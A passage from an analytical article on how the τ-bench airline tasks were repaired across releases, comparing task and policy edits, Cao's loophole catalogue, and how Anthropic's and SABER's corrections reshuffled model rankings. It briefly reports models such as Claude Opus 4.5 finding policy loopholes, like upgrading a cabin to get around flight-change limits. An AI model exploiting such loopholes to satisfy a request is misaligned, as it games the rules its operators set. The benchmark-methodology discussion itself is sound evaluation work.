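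Sierra edited the tasks too. Cao compared the files from June 2025 with those from March 2026 and found changes to 29 airline tasks, though the release summary gives the number as 27. The airline and retail policies were byte-for-byte identical in both versions.

Sierra's announcement says the changes resolve incorrect answers and ambiguities and bring the scoring closer to the real policy and system behaviour. *tau bench explained*, a guide from the software vendor Future AGI, quotes a fuller description, which says the fixes also removed impossible constraints and added missing fallbacks (instructions telling the customer what to do if the first request fails). According to Cao, Sierra's detailed notes list Tasks 13, 29, 32 and 45 under "Policy Loophole Prevention". Sierra therefore recognised that the policy was part of the problem in those four tasks, but it doesn't explain in the announcement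 why it left the policy text unchanged.

A practical reason to edit a task's script instead of the policy is that the edit affects only that task, while a new policy sentence changes the agent's instructions in all 50. The 21 airline tasks that Sierra didn't edit can also serve as a control. If an agent's score on those tasks changes between releases, the cause must be something other than the task edits, such as a different model playing the customer.

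The drawback is that anyone who writes a new task has to work out again what the unclear clauses mean. Cao would instead clarify the policy on three disputed points: compensation for delays, upgrading in order to change flights, and cancelling in order to rebook. Each clarification takes one or two sentences and applies to every future task. But Cao didn't run any agents with the new sentences, so we don't know how they would affect scores.

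### Tasks 32 and 45 after the repair

Before the repair, Ivan Rossi (Task 32) could upgrade from basic economy and then change his flights, but the agent had to refuse the customer with a family emergency (Task 45). Sierra rewrote both scripts. Ivan now asks to upgrade first and then separately change the flights, which also settles whether one tool call is enough. The other customer's script now includes the line "Under NO circumstances will you upgrade your cabin."

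Cao describes the result as opposite answers to the same policy question. They are opposite outcomes, but they don't contradict each other:

| | If an upgrade lifts the limit on flight changes | If the limit survives an upgrade | Answer in τ³-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 32, customer asks to upgrade | Upgrade, then change the flights | Refuse the flight change | Upgrade, then change the flights |
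| Task 45, customer refuses to upgrade | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Both answers are correct if an upgrade lifts the limit. Ivan upgrades and gets his nonstop flight, while the other customer stays in basic economy, so can't change anything. The old scripts were inconsistent because they gave an agent no reason to treat the two customers differently, and the repair fixed this.

Only Task 32 still has a problem. Sierra chose the first reading but didn't put it in the policy, so an agent that takes the second reading will still score 0. This is a realistic worry because Kimi K2 Thinking took the second reading when Cao tested it on the original task. It acknowledged that Ivan could change cabin but concluded that the restriction on his flights would still apply.

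The same check can be applied to all seven tasks that Cao linked to loopholes:

| Tasks | What τ³-bench changed | Which agents can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 13 and 45 | The customer refuses the workaround | Agents with either reading |
| 29 and 32 | The workaround is the correct answer | Agents that think the policy allows it |
| 2, 5 and 27 | The customer won't change or cancel, and gets no certificate | Agents that read the compensation clause strictly |

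By this count, only two of the seven repairs made the ambiguity irrelevant. It still matters in Tasks 2, 5 and 27, because the lenient reading allows a certificate even if the customer doesn't change or cancel, so Noah Muller would get his $50. Cao argues that both readings now produce the same answer in these tasks because the customer refuses to do either. But Cao's own catalogue lists a customer who wants compensation but no change as a situation the policy doesn't settle.

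Cuadron and colleagues repaired Ivan's task differently, by accepting both the two-step change and a direct change to the nonstop flight. An agent that combines the steps can now pass, but one that refuses the flight change still fails.

### Testing the proposed sentence

Cao's sentence for this dispute forbids the agent from proposing an upgrade to get around a restriction unless the customer explicitly requests it. In Task 45, the customer never asks for an upgrade, so the agent refuses, as the reference answer requires. In Task 32, Ivan asks for one, so the agent may go ahead. The sentence implies but doesn't state that his upgrade makes the flight change possible, so an agent that shared Kimi's reading could still defend a refusal.

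Suppose Ana wants to move her basic economy flight from 20 May to 22 May and would accept an upgrade if the agent offered one. Under Cao's sentence, the agent must not offer one, so she stays on her original flight.

The sentence doesn't work if the conversation goes slightly differently. Suppose Ana asks for an economy seat because she wants one, pays the difference, and only then asks about 22 May. The agent hasn't proposed anything, so the sentence doesn't apply, and the policy again leaves it unclear whether her ticket keeps its old limits. Ana's second request can't be settled without a rule about this, although Cao argues that the policy doesn't need one.

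A sentence that grants permission has the opposite gap. "After an upgrade, the rules of the new cabin apply" settles what Ana may do once she has upgraded, but not whether the agent should tell her about the option. An agent that offers the upgrade and one that doesn't would both comply with the policy but leave the database in different states.

| Customer | Cao's sentence | "The rules of the new cabin apply" | Both |
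|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan, who asks to upgrade and then change | Allow, by implication | Allow | Allow |
| Task 45, who refuses to upgrade | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ana, who would accept an upgrade if offered | Refuse | Unclear | Refuse |
| Ana, who upgrades first and then asks to change | Unclear | Allow | Allow |

An author could combine them as follows:

"After a cabin change, the rules of the new cabin apply. Do not suggest a cabin change as a way to change flights, but carry one out if the customer asks for it."

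An author who would rather the agent tell Ana about the upgrade can replace the second sentence with an instruction to do so. Either way, the policy needs one sentence about what is allowed and another about what the agent should mention without being asked.

Cao's sentence on cancelling and rebooking has a similar weakness. It forbids the agent from proposing this workaround unless the customer "explicitly requests it". Cao says it fits Task 29, in which a customer wants to fly to a different New York airport, because the customer's request implies cancelling and rebooking. But an implied request isn't explicit, so an agent that took the sentence literally might fail the task. Trying each new sentence on a few invented customers, including some who never mention the issue, would catch problems like these before anyone pays for new runs.

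### How a repair changes comparisons

One might hope that correcting a benchmark would raise every model's score by about the same amount and leave the ranking alone. Anthropic's results before and after its own corrections to the τ²-bench airline tasks show otherwise:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
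| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 looked equal on the original tasks, but Opus 4.5 leads by 10.4 points on the corrected ones. A footnote in the same document gives Opus 4.5's original score as 67.9% instead of 70.1%, without explaining the difference. If the footnote is right, Opus 4.5 was about two points behind Sonnet 4.5 before the correction.

Sonnet 4.5's seven-point lead over Opus 4.1 disappeared, and Opus 4.1 now leads by half a point. That gap equals only a quarter of a task, which is too small to show which model is better.

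A ceiling may explain part of this. Cuadron and colleagues estimated that faulty tasks had limited airline scores to roughly 70%, and Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both scored about that. Two models at a ceiling will score about the same even if one is much better. But a ceiling can't explain why Opus 4.1, which scored below it, gained twice as much as Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic corrected several kinds of fault in the tasks and the grading at once and doesn't report how much each contributed, so these gains shouldn't all be attributed to the policy loopholes that Opus 4.5 had found. A benchmark author could separate the effects by correcting the faults in groups, such as wrong answers first and then unclear clauses, and measuring the scores after each group.

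Anthropic was also correcting a test of its own model, which creates a risk of bias even if every correction is right. A developer who reads its model's failures will find the tasks the model failed unfairly, but is less likely to notice the tasks it passed undeservedly. Another company's model may have failed for different reasons that nobody examined. However, Anthropic submitted its corrections to the benchmark's maintainers, which let others inspect them, and Sierra's announcement credits several contributions from Anthropic.

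The repair in *SABER* is a useful comparison because the researchers didn't work for the developers of the three models they tested. It changed the ranking even more:

| Model | Original airline tasks | τ-Bench Verified airline tasks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 33.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 9.2 |

GPT-5 went from last to first. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the original scores were within six points of one another, so the original ranking was not very reliable. But a gain of 33.6 points is far too large to come from variation between runs. Cao's data also suggest that faulty tasks held GPT-5 back. Without the seven tasks linked to loopholes, its lead over Kimi K2 Thinking would grow from 12.5 to 16.2 points.

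#### Conclusions about methods can change too

Cuadron and colleagues were mainly testing a safeguard, also called SABER. Before an agent changes any data, the safeguard reminds it of the relevant rules and asks the customer to confirm the action. It also removes parts of the conversation that are no longer needed.

| Model | Gain from the safeguard, original tasks | Gain from the safeguard, corrected tasks |
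|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.3 points | 3.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 14.0 points | 19.7 points |

The safeguard's gains here are larger on the corrected tasks for Sonnet 4 and Qwen3, but most of GPT-5's gain disappeared, although the paper describes the gains as consistently larger. A company that used GPT-5 and trusted the original tasks would have expected much more from the safeguard than it delivers on the corrected ones. Anyone who has used a benchmark to choose between methods should therefore repeat that comparison after a repair, even if they don't care how the models rank.

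### Repairing rules that are too severe

Most of these repairs deal with missing information or wrong answers. A policy can also need repair because it forbids too much. Suppose an author adds a rule that customers can't change a flight in the week before departure, and 12 of the 50 tasks now end in refusal. An agent that does nothing would pass many of those 12.

The author could respond in three ways:

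- Keep the rule and correct the 12 reference answers.
- Keep the rule but move most of the 12 customers' trips to later dates.
- Narrow the rule, for example to the last 24 hours before departure.

The first option is right if the benchmark is supposed to test refusals and few other tasks do. Otherwise the second is usually better, because two or three tasks are enough to test the new rule and the rest can go back to testing something else. Narrowing the rule makes sense if the author didn't intend it to be so broad, but it changes the policy for all 50 tasks.

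The author should drop a task if no change to its dates or other details can make it solvable and refusing would also break a rule. Princeton excluded tasks whose dates made the request impossible. Moving the dates would have preserved those tasks, but Princeton would have had to check the flights, prices and reference answers again.

An overly complex policy may need less text. Most of the loopholes in Cao's catalogue are in clauses that no task tests. If the author doesn't plan to write a task about such a clause, deleting it is often better than clarifying it. Deleting it makes the policy a little less realistic but leaves fewer interactions to check.

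### Which version a score belongs to

Once a benchmark has been repaired several times, a result labelled "airline" can refer to quite different tests. According to Future AGI, the 2024 repository now warns that its tasks "are not updated" and directs readers to its successor. Someone who installs the original will still get the uncorrected tasks.

Evaluators also differ in how they treat the airline domain. Anthropic's summary of results for Opus 4.5 has rows for retail and telecom but puts the airline scores in a footnote. NVIDIA's *tau2_bench*, the documentation for version 26.03 of an evaluation package, still includes all three domains and notes that Artificial Analysis uses the telecom domain for its index of models.

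Some packages combine tasks from different releases of a benchmark. Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmark software hosted by the UK government, includes the τ²-bench domains and a banking domain from a later revision. The package's version number therefore doesn't necessarily identify the version of each task.

Even scores on the same tasks can come from different test conditions. Inspect Evals reports 58.0% for GPT-5 on the airline tasks, from one trial per task with no limit on messages. The benchmark's leaderboard lists 62.5%, from four trials per task with a limit of 100 messages. The standard error of the Inspect Evals score is 7.1 points, so chance could easily explain the difference.

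The software that controls the agent can matter far more. On *TAU-bench Airline*, an older leaderboard from the Princeton team, the model o4-mini at its "High" setting scored 56% with one control program and 18% with another. Anyone who publishes a score should therefore state the exact snapshot of the tasks, the policy, the control software, the model that plays the customer, and the number of trials.

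### Rules for the next version

An author can choose a repair by asking what is wrong:

1. **Edit the policy** if its text supports two answers and the difference could affect more than one task. This includes clauses that no current task uses but a future one might.
2. **Edit the task** if the policy is clear but the script leaves out a necessary choice, or the reference answer is wrong. A script edit is also a reasonable temporary fix for an unclear clause if every defensible reading then leads to the same result, as in Task 45.
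3. **Drop the task** if it has no permitted solution, duplicates another test, or would cost more to repair than it is worth. If it was the only test of a clause, write a replacement.

What happens to old scores depends on what the change affects:

| Change | What old results need |
|---|---|
| Drop a task | Recalculate the average from saved results |
| Correct a reference answer or scoring test | Regrade saved runs |
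| Edit one customer's script or data | Run that task again |
| Edit the policy or a tool that every agent receives | Run every task again |

Regrading works only if the benchmark saved enough of each run, including the final database and the messages. Regrading also isn't enough if the author changed the script at the same time, as Sierra did with Task 2.

Policy edits require the most new runs, so it makes sense to save them up and publish them with other repairs. The 26 results on *TAU-bench Airline*, each from one run of the 50 tasks, cost about $1,250 in total. At those prices, and assuming that all tasks cost the same, running the 29 tasks that Sierra edited would cost about $725. Editing the policy as well would have meant running the other 21 tasks, for about $525 more, and checking their reference answers against the new text. That extra work seems worthwhile for a benchmark that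 many companies use, especially since Yano and colleagues still judged about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid in 2026.

The author should publish a reason for each change and run several agents on both the old and new versions. Terminal-Bench did something similar for version 2.1, whose release note charts how success rates changed on the 28 repaired tasks. Reviewers should also inspect tasks that agents passed, preferably without knowing which company's model produced each run. Otherwise the repairs will tend to favour the models whose failures the reviewers read.

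Some old models will no longer be available, so their scores should stay in a separate table for the old version. Adding the average gain to these scores would be misleading, because the gains in *SABER* ranged from 9 to 34 points.
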